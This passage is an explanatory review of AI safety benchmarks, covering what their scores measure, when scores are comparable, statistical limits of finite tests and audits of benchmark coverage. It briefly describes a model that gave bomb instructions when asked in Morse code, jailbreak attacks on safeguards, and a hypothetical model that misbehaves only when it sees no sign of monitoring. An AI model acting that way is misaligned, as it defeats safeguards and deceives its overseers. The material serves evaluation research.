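# Safety benchmarks for AI: what they cover and when their scores can be compared

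## What a safety benchmark scores, and what makes two scores comparable

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions, requests or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers give it to many AI models to measure some property connected with harm. Depending on the benchmark, the score may measure how often a model refuses criminal requests, how often it repeats popular falsehoods, whether it acts dangerously when it controls software tools, or how much it knows about making weapons. HarmBench, from 2024, has 400 items designed to draw harmful behaviour out of a language model. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, averages five benchmarks, including HarmBench, into one number per model. AILuminate, which the nonprofit association MLCommons built with help from the AI Verify Foundation, gives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

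Computer scientists have used benchmarks for decades to rank programs at tasks such as recognising images, where a higher score means a better program. Safety benchmarks also require a judgement about harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI models in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* GPT-5 is far more knowledgeable and coherent than the much older GPT-2, but one may judge it less safe because GPT-2 could not help anybody design a weapon.

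Developers publish safety scores in the documents that accompany a new model, buyers consult them, and regulators have begun to ask for them. These readers need to know how much of what could go wrong the test covers, and whether a score of 95% means the same thing for two different models.

### From "safety" to a percentage

Nobody can observe safety directly, so researchers have to choose what to measure instead. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a framework from the social sciences for laying out those choices. A researcher starts with the broad idea and its rival meanings, narrows it to an explicit written definition, builds instruments that fit the definition (prompts, judges, scoring rules), and only then collects measurements. Wallach and colleagues criticize machine-learning researchers for often going straight from the broad idea to the instruments, which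 leaves everyone else to guess the definition.

The MLCommons benchmark, described in the technical report *AILuminate* (2025), tests safety only in how a general-purpose chatbot answers a single message in US English. The working group that set this scope, made up mostly of researchers and engineers, also chose twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to legal advice without a disclaimer, and specified what an answer in each may contain. The sample prompt "How do I make a bomb?" fits most naturally under indiscriminate weapons, a category that includes high-yield explosives. Under the group's rule, which another committee could have drawn differently, an answer may describe such weapons, and even their creation, but may not enable, encourage or endorse making them.

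Testers choose how to word each prompt and what kind of user it imitates, and these choices can greatly affect how the model responds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Testers also set the model's standing instructions, the amount of randomness in its output and the maximum length of its answers, and they decide whether to apply the company's filters.

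Then a judge, which can be a person, program or model, determines whether the response counts as safe, correct or successful. MLCommons uses several language models trained to judge responses, and people rate a small share of the responses to check the models' judgments. If the chatbot explains in general terms why explosives explode but gives no recipe, the response passes under the MLCommons rules, which accept generic information too indirect to act on unless the user shows malicious intent. A judge that looks only for an outright refusal would fail the same response.

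When judges mark responses on a scale, the benchmark score also depends on how those marks are converted into a score. In HELM Safety, two language models mark each response on a five-point scale, and HELM averages their marks. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) re-analysed those data in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. A response with one full mark and one mark just below it therefore gets nearly full credit under HELM's rule but no credit under theirs.

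Last comes the arithmetic. If 950 of 1,000 responses pass, the model scores 95%. Even this step contains a decision, because a plain percentage gives a working bomb recipe the same weight as tax advice without a disclaimer. (Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity.)

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

People use "safety evaluation" for tests of three different things, and whether a high score is good depends on which one the test measures.

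A dangerous capability is something harmful that a system can do when testers set it up and prompt it to do its best, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Testers deliberately try to raise the score through prompting, tools, computing power and extra training, a process called elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers run proxy tasks and compare the model's performance with a threshold beyond which severe harm becomes possible. On these tests, a high score is worrying, and a low score is reassuring only to the extent that the elicitation was good.

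A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways, for example flatter a user, take a gamble, or state something it does not know. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more of a capability always helps with a task, whereas a propensity usually has an ideal range, and too little or too much of it causes problems. In one of their items, the model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the certain $10, a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, and only a model between the two takes the 50% chance of $30, which is the best option. A higher propensity score therefore can't be interpreted as better or worse until someone has specified the ideal range.

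A safeguard is a trained refusal, a filter or another measure that stops a system from giving harmful help. Testers often measure its strength by trying to obtain unsafe output and reporting the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that a judge counts as met. A low attack success rate is good, and so is a high rate of refusal on harmful requests. But a model that refused everything would score perfectly on such a test, so some benchmarks also count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful.

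Safeguards overlap with propensities, because a trained refusal is itself a tendency. A draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers classified refusal as a propensity. Separating safeguards from capability causes more practical trouble, because a model that refuses to answer virology questions scores badly even if it could answer them. Testers who want to measure capability therefore need a version of the model that does not refuse, and they do not always get one. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Meta had published cybersecurity results for models "without guardrails" that still refused requests.

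These scores can't be added together either. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation and the usefulness of any harmful content that gets through (severity), each in its own unit, and keeps the results separate. They argue that a knowledge score alone overstates the risk, because a model may have hazardous knowledge and still refuse to provide it. A resistance score alone understates the risk, because a model that refuses nearly every request may give workable instructions when it does comply. A severity score covers only the responses given when the model complies, so it has to be read with the rate of compliance.

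### Coverage and comparability

Coverage is the share of the relevant behaviours, capabilities and conditions of use that a set of tests examines. Two developers could each announce that their model refuses 95% of harmful requests, after testing on different lists of 200 requests. If one list has 40 requests each on fraud, weapons, self-harm, hacking and harassment, and the other has only requests for insults, the second developer has learned nothing about how their model handles requests about weapons. If every request on both lists is a single message in English, neither developer knows how their model behaves in a long conversation or in Hindi.

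Using the same list for both models would help, but a single total can still hide differences between them. Suppose both models are tested on the mixed list and each again refuses 190 requests. One fails to refuse two requests on each of the five topics, so it refuses 95% on every topic. The other's ten failures are all on weapons, where it refuses 75% of requests. Stewart and colleagues warn that models with equal totals can differ sharply on a specific behaviour, so a ranking by total cannot show that one model is safer in any particular respect.

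Two scores are comparable when the difference between them can be read as a difference between the things measured. Testing one model with filters and another without them can make their scores incomparable. Suppose a model refuses 98% of a list of harmful requests with its company's filters on and 70% with them off, while a rival tested on the same list without filters refuses 85%. Comparing 98% with 85% makes the first model seem better trained, but its refusal rate without filters is 15 percentage points lower than the rival's.

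Both of the first model's numbers are right, because they measure different things. The 98% applies to someone who uses the company's chat service, and the 70% to someone who has obtained the model itself. In statistics, the exact quantity that a reported score is meant to estimate is called the estimand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two scores can be compared only if comparing their estimands makes sense and each score is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still make no sense.

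A safety evaluation can have good coverage or comparable scores without having both. Giving every model the same narrow list of test items under identical settings yields comparable scores but poor coverage. A team of experts who spend weeks probing one model in whatever way occurs to them may cover a lot but produce no results that they can compare with another model's.

### Construct validity

Safety, like intelligence or personality, can't be observed directly. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about that property.

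A precise definition of undesirable behaviour doesn't ensure that a benchmark measures safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which any response containing the word "hibiscus" counts as undesirable. All judges would agree on every response and the score would be the same on every run, but it would have nothing to do with safety. Realistic failures are harder to see because the score measures something close to the intended target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it is meant to measure.

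Stewart and colleagues divide the inference from a score into three parts that a reader can check. The data are a table of passes and fails. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant connects the data to the claim, and here it is the assumption that a single tendency to refuse underlies all the responses. If refusing to reproduce copyrighted lyrics and refusing to explain nerve agents reflect separate tendencies, the score combines them, and two models can get the same score with different mixes of the two.

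Researchers check a benchmark's validity in several ways. They examine whether its items cover the whole construct or only an easily measured part of it, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists as content validity. They also check whether its scores agree with other tests of the same thing and diverge from tests of different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks for the same safety concept frequently rank models in different orders. Researchers can also check whether a score predicts anything outside the test.

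Some disputes about validity are disputes about how to define a concept. Bean and colleagues name "harmlessness" as a concept whose definition experts contest, and improving the judge will not settle what it should mean. Wallach and colleagues describe two well-known tests for stereotypes whose designers left such a question open. The tests relied on paid online workers, who had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and could decide differently.

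### What "calibration" can mean

Calibrating a scale fixes what its values mean. Yu and colleagues use the example of temperature, where readings are comparable because the scale is based on physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. In safety testing, "calibration" refers to three separate tasks.

If one model passes 80% of an easy list of items and another passes 60% of a hard one, the raw percentages are a poor guide to which model is better. Some researchers therefore estimate how difficult each item is. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates item difficulty and model ability together from the pattern of passes and fails. These estimates can place models on one scale, but they don't measure how much danger a difference on that scale represents.

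Other benchmarks compare scores with a baseline, which is a reference result from people, another model or a control group. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions about laboratory faults, and practising virologists answer 25%. Without the virologists' result, a reader might think 40% was a low score.

The third job is to weight scores by real use. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, they use refusal rates of 95.1% on hateful content and 84.8% on sexual content. Hateful requests make up about 1.4 in every 1,000, which gives roughly 70 answered requests per million. Sexual requests make up about 59 in every 1,000, which gives about 9,000 per million. (Their table gives 1,200,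 which does not follow from their formula.) A difference of ten points in refusal rate therefore corresponds to a more than hundredfold difference in exposure. The method assumes that the model refuses real users as often as it refuses test prompts, which needs separate evidence.

### Release decisions and regulation

These distinctions matter most when a company decides whether and in what form to release a model. Bowen and colleagues explain the implications of testing a model with and without its safeguards.

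| Dangerous capability, safeguards off | Refusal, safeguards on | What it suggests about release |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe through the company's own servers, and as a model for anyone to download |
| None found | Weak | Possibly safe for now; the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Found | Strong | Possibly safe through the company's servers, with restrictions; too risky to let outsiders have the model itself |
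| Found | Weak | No release without stronger safeguards |

Either column alone would mislead, because strong refusal appears both in the safest row and in a row where theft of the model would be a disaster. "None found" is also a weaker claim than "none", since testers cannot always bring out everything a model can do.

European regulators now ask for several of these measurements at once. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Those providers must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must assess propensities as well as capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation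 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a further requirement, to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what potential misusers could achieve. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that people place disproportionate trust in benchmarks as regulation comes to rely on them.

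Company reports can be hard for regulators to compare. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that Google had evaluated Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, while Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons-related capabilities but did not define "low". Comparing the two companies' figures therefore meant comparing a model with safeguards to one largely without them.

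## What a finite set of test questions can and cannot show

A company that reports no failures in a safety test may have run 30 items or 30,000. In either case, statisticians can calculate how strong the evidence is if the items are a random sample of the situations that matter. Benchmark items are rarely such a sample, and some questions about capabilities and propensities would remain even if they were.

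### What zero failures rule out

Let p be the true rate at which a model fails, and suppose a tester draws n items at random and independently. The model passes any one item with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a model passes all n items on a test, its true failure rate has a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher than this bound, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every item. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

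| Items, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A model that fails almost one request in ten could pass 30 in a row without extraordinary luck. If a model fails none of 1,000 items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.30%, and a single failure would raise that bound to about 0.47%.

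A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.99999^1,000) of turning up at least once in a 1,000-item test. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it would need about 300,000 items. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, this failure would happen about 10,000 times.

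Ruling out more common failures takes fewer prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%. AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, is long enough for that, but the result applies only to the overall failure rate on the kinds of requests the list samples. A tester who wants a separate guarantee for each of ten topics has only 52 items per topic. At the same 5% risk, 52 items without a failure give an upper bound of about 5.6% on the failure rate for that topic.

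The number of test runs needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, needs about 45 runs without a failure to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Certifying the same rate with 95% confidence would take 59.

### When the items are not a random sample of use

The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmark items often come in families. If a developer writes 100 requests and rephrases each in ten ways, the benchmark has 1,000 items. If a model reacts identically to all ten wordings of each request, it has taken only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.3%. The choice of unit also changes the bound in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), where an automated evaluator raised no false signals on 20 components. This gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Counting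 each component separately under each test condition gives 54 clean results and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive.

Wording can also bias a score in a way that more questions don't average out. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) point out that a benchmark's author usually phrases all the questions in a similar style. If a model does well with that style, every item overstates its performance. They tested seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, comparing the original wording with many paraphrases. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original score was systematically too high or too low, by as much as 15 percentage points. These were not safety tasks, but a benchmark of harmful requests written by one team could have the same problem.

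A more serious failure occurs when the benchmark leaves out a kind of use altogether. Imagine a model that never gives harmful help in response to a single question but does so in 10% of long role-playing conversations, which make up 1% of its use. Its overall failure rate is one in 1,000. A benchmark of single questions would record no failures however long it was, and after a million items the formula would give an upper bound of 0.0003%. The true rate would be more than 300 times higher. (Which risks existing benchmarks leave out is a matter for the audits in the next section.)

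A benchmark can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because test designers often pick requests that are harder to handle than ordinary ones. For deliberate misuse, a random sample of ordinary traffic is the wrong reference, because an attacker keeps changing a request until one version works. The failure rate on an average request may matter less than whether a determined person can find a version that gets through.

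### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures by getting more information from each test query. A tester normally sends a query once and records a pass or a fail. If the tester sends it 1,000 times, the model might refuse 998 times and comply twice. Jones and colleagues call the fraction of attempts on which the model complies, here 0.2%, the query's elicitation probability. Some queries that pass on the first attempt are much more likely than others to fail if sent again. The riskiest queries in a small set give some indication of what a larger set would contain.

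The method takes the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the riskiest query's score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries if the scores belong to a common family of distributions. The researchers fit that line to the ten points and extend it.

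For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful answer in 0.1% of attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so in 1% of attempts. The straight-line rule then predicts about 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Developers may also want to know the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-50,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one would do so would be 86%.

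Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each one, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of answers.

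The forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The probabilities were small, however, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten riskiest queries. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because they can lead a developer to release a model.

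In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether any contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried 100,000 different standing instructions to see which would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Their forecasts for this test were off by five percentage points on average, but the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers caution that a model might behave differently when it can answer freely.

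All these results assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. The researchers did not study what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, but a deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test set of 1,000.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines the first assumption and finds that the forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. For all eleven language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts underestimated the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The paper proposes training the model so that its risk grows more predictably, instead of adjusting the forecast. This training reduced the squared forecast error by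 factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial test settings.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates rare failures by using an unsafe version of the model to produce harmful answers more often, then correcting for how much less likely the original model is to give the same answers. If the unsafe version gives a particular answer once in ten attempts and the original once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that it breaks down if the unsafe version seldom fails in some of the ways the original can. The tester then sees too few of those failures, and the estimate becomes unstable or far too low.

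### Passing and failing a capability test

If a model breaks into a test network without having seen the solution, the tester knows that it can do so. The tester learns much less from a failure, which may mean that the model lacks the skill but may also result from a refusal, a poor prompt, inadequate tools or too little time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that a model with excellent communication skills could fail a persuasion task because it has little tendency to manipulate people.

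Safeguard tests have the same asymmetry with the outcomes reversed. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a safeguard may withstand 1,000 attacks only because the attackers were not very good.

The upper bound from the start of this section doesn't show which explanation is right. Thirty failed attempts at a hacking task give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate for that model with that prompt and those tools. A better prompt could raise the rate, and the bound doesn't limit by how much. Even with the same prompt, an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 9.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops such bounds for agents that do multi-step tasks within a fixed number of attempts, and warns against treating them as unconditional safety claims. The bounds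 depend on assumptions that an audit doesn't check, about how the task works and how test results transfer to other conditions.

Some of the disagreement here is about what "capability" means. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. A well-run test with enough attempts therefore establishes whether a system has a capability. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, instead treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which would break if struck hard enough even if nobody ever strikes it. Test performance is then only evidence of the capability. The first definition is easier to work with, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs the second, because people who misuse the model won't follow the company's test protocol.

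Voudouris and colleagues also consider capabilities that nobody can safely test, such as designing a viable virus. They suggest testing harmless tasks that share the relevant structure with the dangerous one, measuring how success falls as the harmless tasks get harder, and extrapolating to the dangerous task. Engineers, who know which forces matter, estimate a material's strength in a similar way without loading it until it fails. Voudouris and colleagues concede that for AI systems, the main scientific problem is working out which features the harmless and dangerous tasks share.

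### Measuring a tendency

In this account, capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. Testers can measure a capability by varying the demands of a task and seeing how success changes. For arithmetic, they could vary the number of steps and the length of the numbers. They can measure a propensity by varying incentives and seeing how behaviour changes. For a model's tendency to give forbidden advice, they could vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems, and whether the model sees signs of monitoring, none of which changes how hard the advice is to write.

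A larger random sample of requests doesn't measure a propensity. Suppose two models each give forbidden advice in response to 2% of requests, and half the requests include signs of monitoring. The first model gives forbidden advice 2% of the time whether or not those signs are present. The second never gives it when they are present, but does so 4% of the time when they are absent. With a million requests, both averages would be very precise estimates of 2%, but they still wouldn't show that the second model behaves differently when there are signs of monitoring, which is what a safety researcher would most want to know.

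Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmark averages to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight objects into it, including several marked tubes of liquid and a piece of chocolate, and counting how many react. If five react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". Hotter tea would make more objects react, but the number also depends on which objects were used, just as a benchmark average depends on which questions it includes. They propose choosing the features that should affect the behaviour, measuring them independently of the model's performance, and mapping how the probability of the behaviour changes with each. They offer worked illustrations but no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows which cues most strongly bring out deception.

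Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do have experiments. Their starting point is the standard curve for capabilities, in which the probability of success rises with ability θ:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because a propensity has an ideal range, each item gets a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

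P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The factor A makes the probability reach 1 in the middle of the range. For narrow ranges, the researchers steepen the curves so that the probability stays near one half at each limit. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary capability curve.

In the gambling item from the previous section, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale where positive values mean caution. With a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a very cautious model at 3 succeeds about 4% of the time. Given many such items, the researchers estimate a model's position on the scale, θ, by finding the value that makes its pattern of successes and failures most likely.

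The researchers wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice items for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 used a written rubric to assign the limits for each item. They then instructed twelve models to behave with more or less bias, on a scale from −3 to +3, and checked whether the estimates changed accordingly.

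The estimated levels mostly tracked the instructed ones. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the two was at least 0.9. For introversion, however, only four of the twelve models reached that figure, and one had a correlation of just 0.12. A low correlation could mean that the model resisted the instruction, that it couldn't follow it, or that the items measured introversion badly.

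The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict success on six existing benchmarks, rather than on tasks built for the purpose. They trained one program to predict a model's successes from the capabilities that each item demands, and another that also used information about propensities. The extra information made almost no difference when the program had been trained on items from the same benchmark. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it improved predictions for ten of the twelve models. The average gain was statistically significant but small, at 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

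These experiments show that the method can detect a tendency that somebody has told a model to have. They provide much weaker evidence about tendencies that arise on their own, and none of the four propensities tested is among the most worrying. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided items for 28 propensities, including the need for power and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote the items, each with an intended range, and GPT-5.1 estimated the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. This comparison checks only the items, since the researchers have not yet used them to estimate any system's propensities. Each item has a limit on only one side, so no item penalizes both too much and too little of a tendency.

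### What more items would change

Doubling the number of items drawn at random from the right population would roughly halve the upper bound. More items would also improve forecasts of rare failures. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average forecast error for the riskiest query from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

More items of the same kind would not add a missing type of conversation, correct a bias in the wording or reveal what a better prompt could bring out. Testers need different items or a different test procedure for that, which can make their estimates less precise. Suppose a tester has 1,000 requests and wants to know whether monitoring and urgency affect a model's behaviour. Dividing the requests among the four combinations of these conditions leaves 250 in each. If all of them pass, the upper bound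 on the failure rate is 1.2% for each combination, compared with 0.3% for the whole set. The tester would learn more about when the model might fail, but less about its average failure rate.

Testers can instead search for failures directly, by optimizing prompts or retraining a model until it misbehaves. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if testers look in the wrong place. A successful search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, so it can complement a random sample but not replace one.

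## Audits of which risks the existing benchmarks cover

Several research teams have collected AI safety benchmarks and sorted them by the risks they test. Most of these audits count what researchers have published, but one counts the questions in benchmarks that large developers tend to cite when they release a model. Neither kind of count shows what is known about a particular model, because a published benchmark may not have been run on that model and the counts leave out tests that developers run privately.

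### Two earlier reviews

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations. Few of them tested anything other than text. Several ethical and social risks had no evaluation, and most evaluations tested a model without the people and settings around it.

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues catalogued 144 publicly available text datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. They started with 44 datasets they already knew, added 51 that other researchers suggested after the list went online, and found the last 49 by following references. They say a keyword search would have returned thousands of papers and still missed datasets whose authors never mention "safety".

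Of the 25 datasets from 2018 to 2021, 14 were devoted to demographic bias. By the end of 2024, 53 datasets covered several aspects of safety at once, 33 covered bias, 25 covered one narrow aspect such as flattering the user, and 23 covered moral and social values. The other ten had more specialised purposes, such as developing filters for chat services. More than two thirds of the collection dates from 2023 and 2024.

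### Known and unknown risks

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks, the most of any recent audit. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, along with a preprint library, for English-language papers that mentioned "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. They then coded the benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, new batches added nothing to the coding scheme, but they continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked the first author's coding of every benchmark.

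They sorted the benchmarks with a grid from risk management that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Class | What the benchmarks test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks, with triggers written in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard) | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected risks whose exact form is still open, for example by having software search for new jailbreaks | 33 |
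| Unknown knowns | Problems that researchers elsewhere understand but safety testers rarely examine, such as how a model copes with data unlike its training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had predicted, such as herding among several interacting models | 2 |

About 81% of the benchmarks test only for what their designers already expected. That is a fair warning, but the numbers at the bottom of the table are small partly because of how the classes are defined. A benchmark needs items and a scoring rule, and nobody can write either for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Researchers can only make a test open-ended enough to reveal unexpected behaviour. Once they publish what they find, it becomes a known risk, and any repeat of the test belongs in the top row.

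The search also affects the counts. Its terms did not include "robustness", "hallucination" or "jailbreak", so it would have missed papers about unfamiliar data that never used the vocabulary of safety. Those papers are the natural candidates for the "unknown knowns" row. The search stopped when new patterns ran out, which is a better way to discover what kinds of benchmark exist than to estimate how common each kind is. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative trends. These problems probably don't reverse a split of 170 to 40, but the difference between five and two means very little.

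They also found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks test the model on isolated single messages, and that only 72 include an explicit statement of what they miss.

### Grading how bad a failure is

For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Of the 36 that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 have a principled basis for those levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or an acceptable use policy. In the other 22, the levels are based on the authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis.

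The reason behind the grades matters because the grades can change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They took severity levels from 0 to 3 from a clinical scale and used expert judgement to convert them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one chatbot fails eight scenarios at level 1 and another fails a single scenario at level 3. Counting failures makes the second chatbot look much safer. With the experts' weights, the first scores 0.8 and the second 1, so the first looks slightly safer. If the weights rose from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the totals would be about 2.7 and 1, and the second would look safer again.

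Severity is separate from how often people make a given kind of request, which Yu and colleagues also use as a weight. (Their main table of those results swaps the figures for sexual and violent content. According to their appendix, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of sexual requests, rather than 84.8%, which gives about 11,500 answered requests per million.)

### The EU's list of capabilities and propensities

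In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether common benchmarks match the list of risks in the EU's Code of Practice. As they describe it, the Code names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that matter for severe, large-scale risks.

The researchers identified 23 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, based on the companies' public documents. Only MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, appeared in documents from all five companies. The researchers picked the five benchmarks that seemed most likely to bear on the Code: MMLU, BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (popular falsehoods), CommonsenseQA and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU.

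A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with every capability and propensity it tests. It found no questions on three of the capabilities (evading human oversight, self-replicating or self-improving, and automating AI research) or on two of the propensities (colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them). It found only 31 questions on offensive hacking and 17 on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

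The best-known figures from the audit by Prandi and colleagues are that benchmarks devote, on average, 61.6% of their questions to hallucination and 31.2% to unreliable performance. The tables show that these are shares of all questions, although the paper calls them shares of "regulatory-relevant questions". Gemini gave the hallucination label to 738 of TruthfulQA's 790 questions (93%) and to 4,018 of BBQ's 58,492 (7%). The 61.6% is the average of these shares over the six benchmarks, so TruthfulQA counts as much as the much larger MMLU. If each question counted equally, the share would be about 55%. The percentages also overlap, because one question can have several labels, and those for hallucination, unreliable performance and discriminatory bias (17.2%) already add up to 110%.

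The overlap is a bigger problem when the researchers estimate coverage of the Code's four main risks. The Code does not say which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so the researchers matched them themselves and added up the labels.

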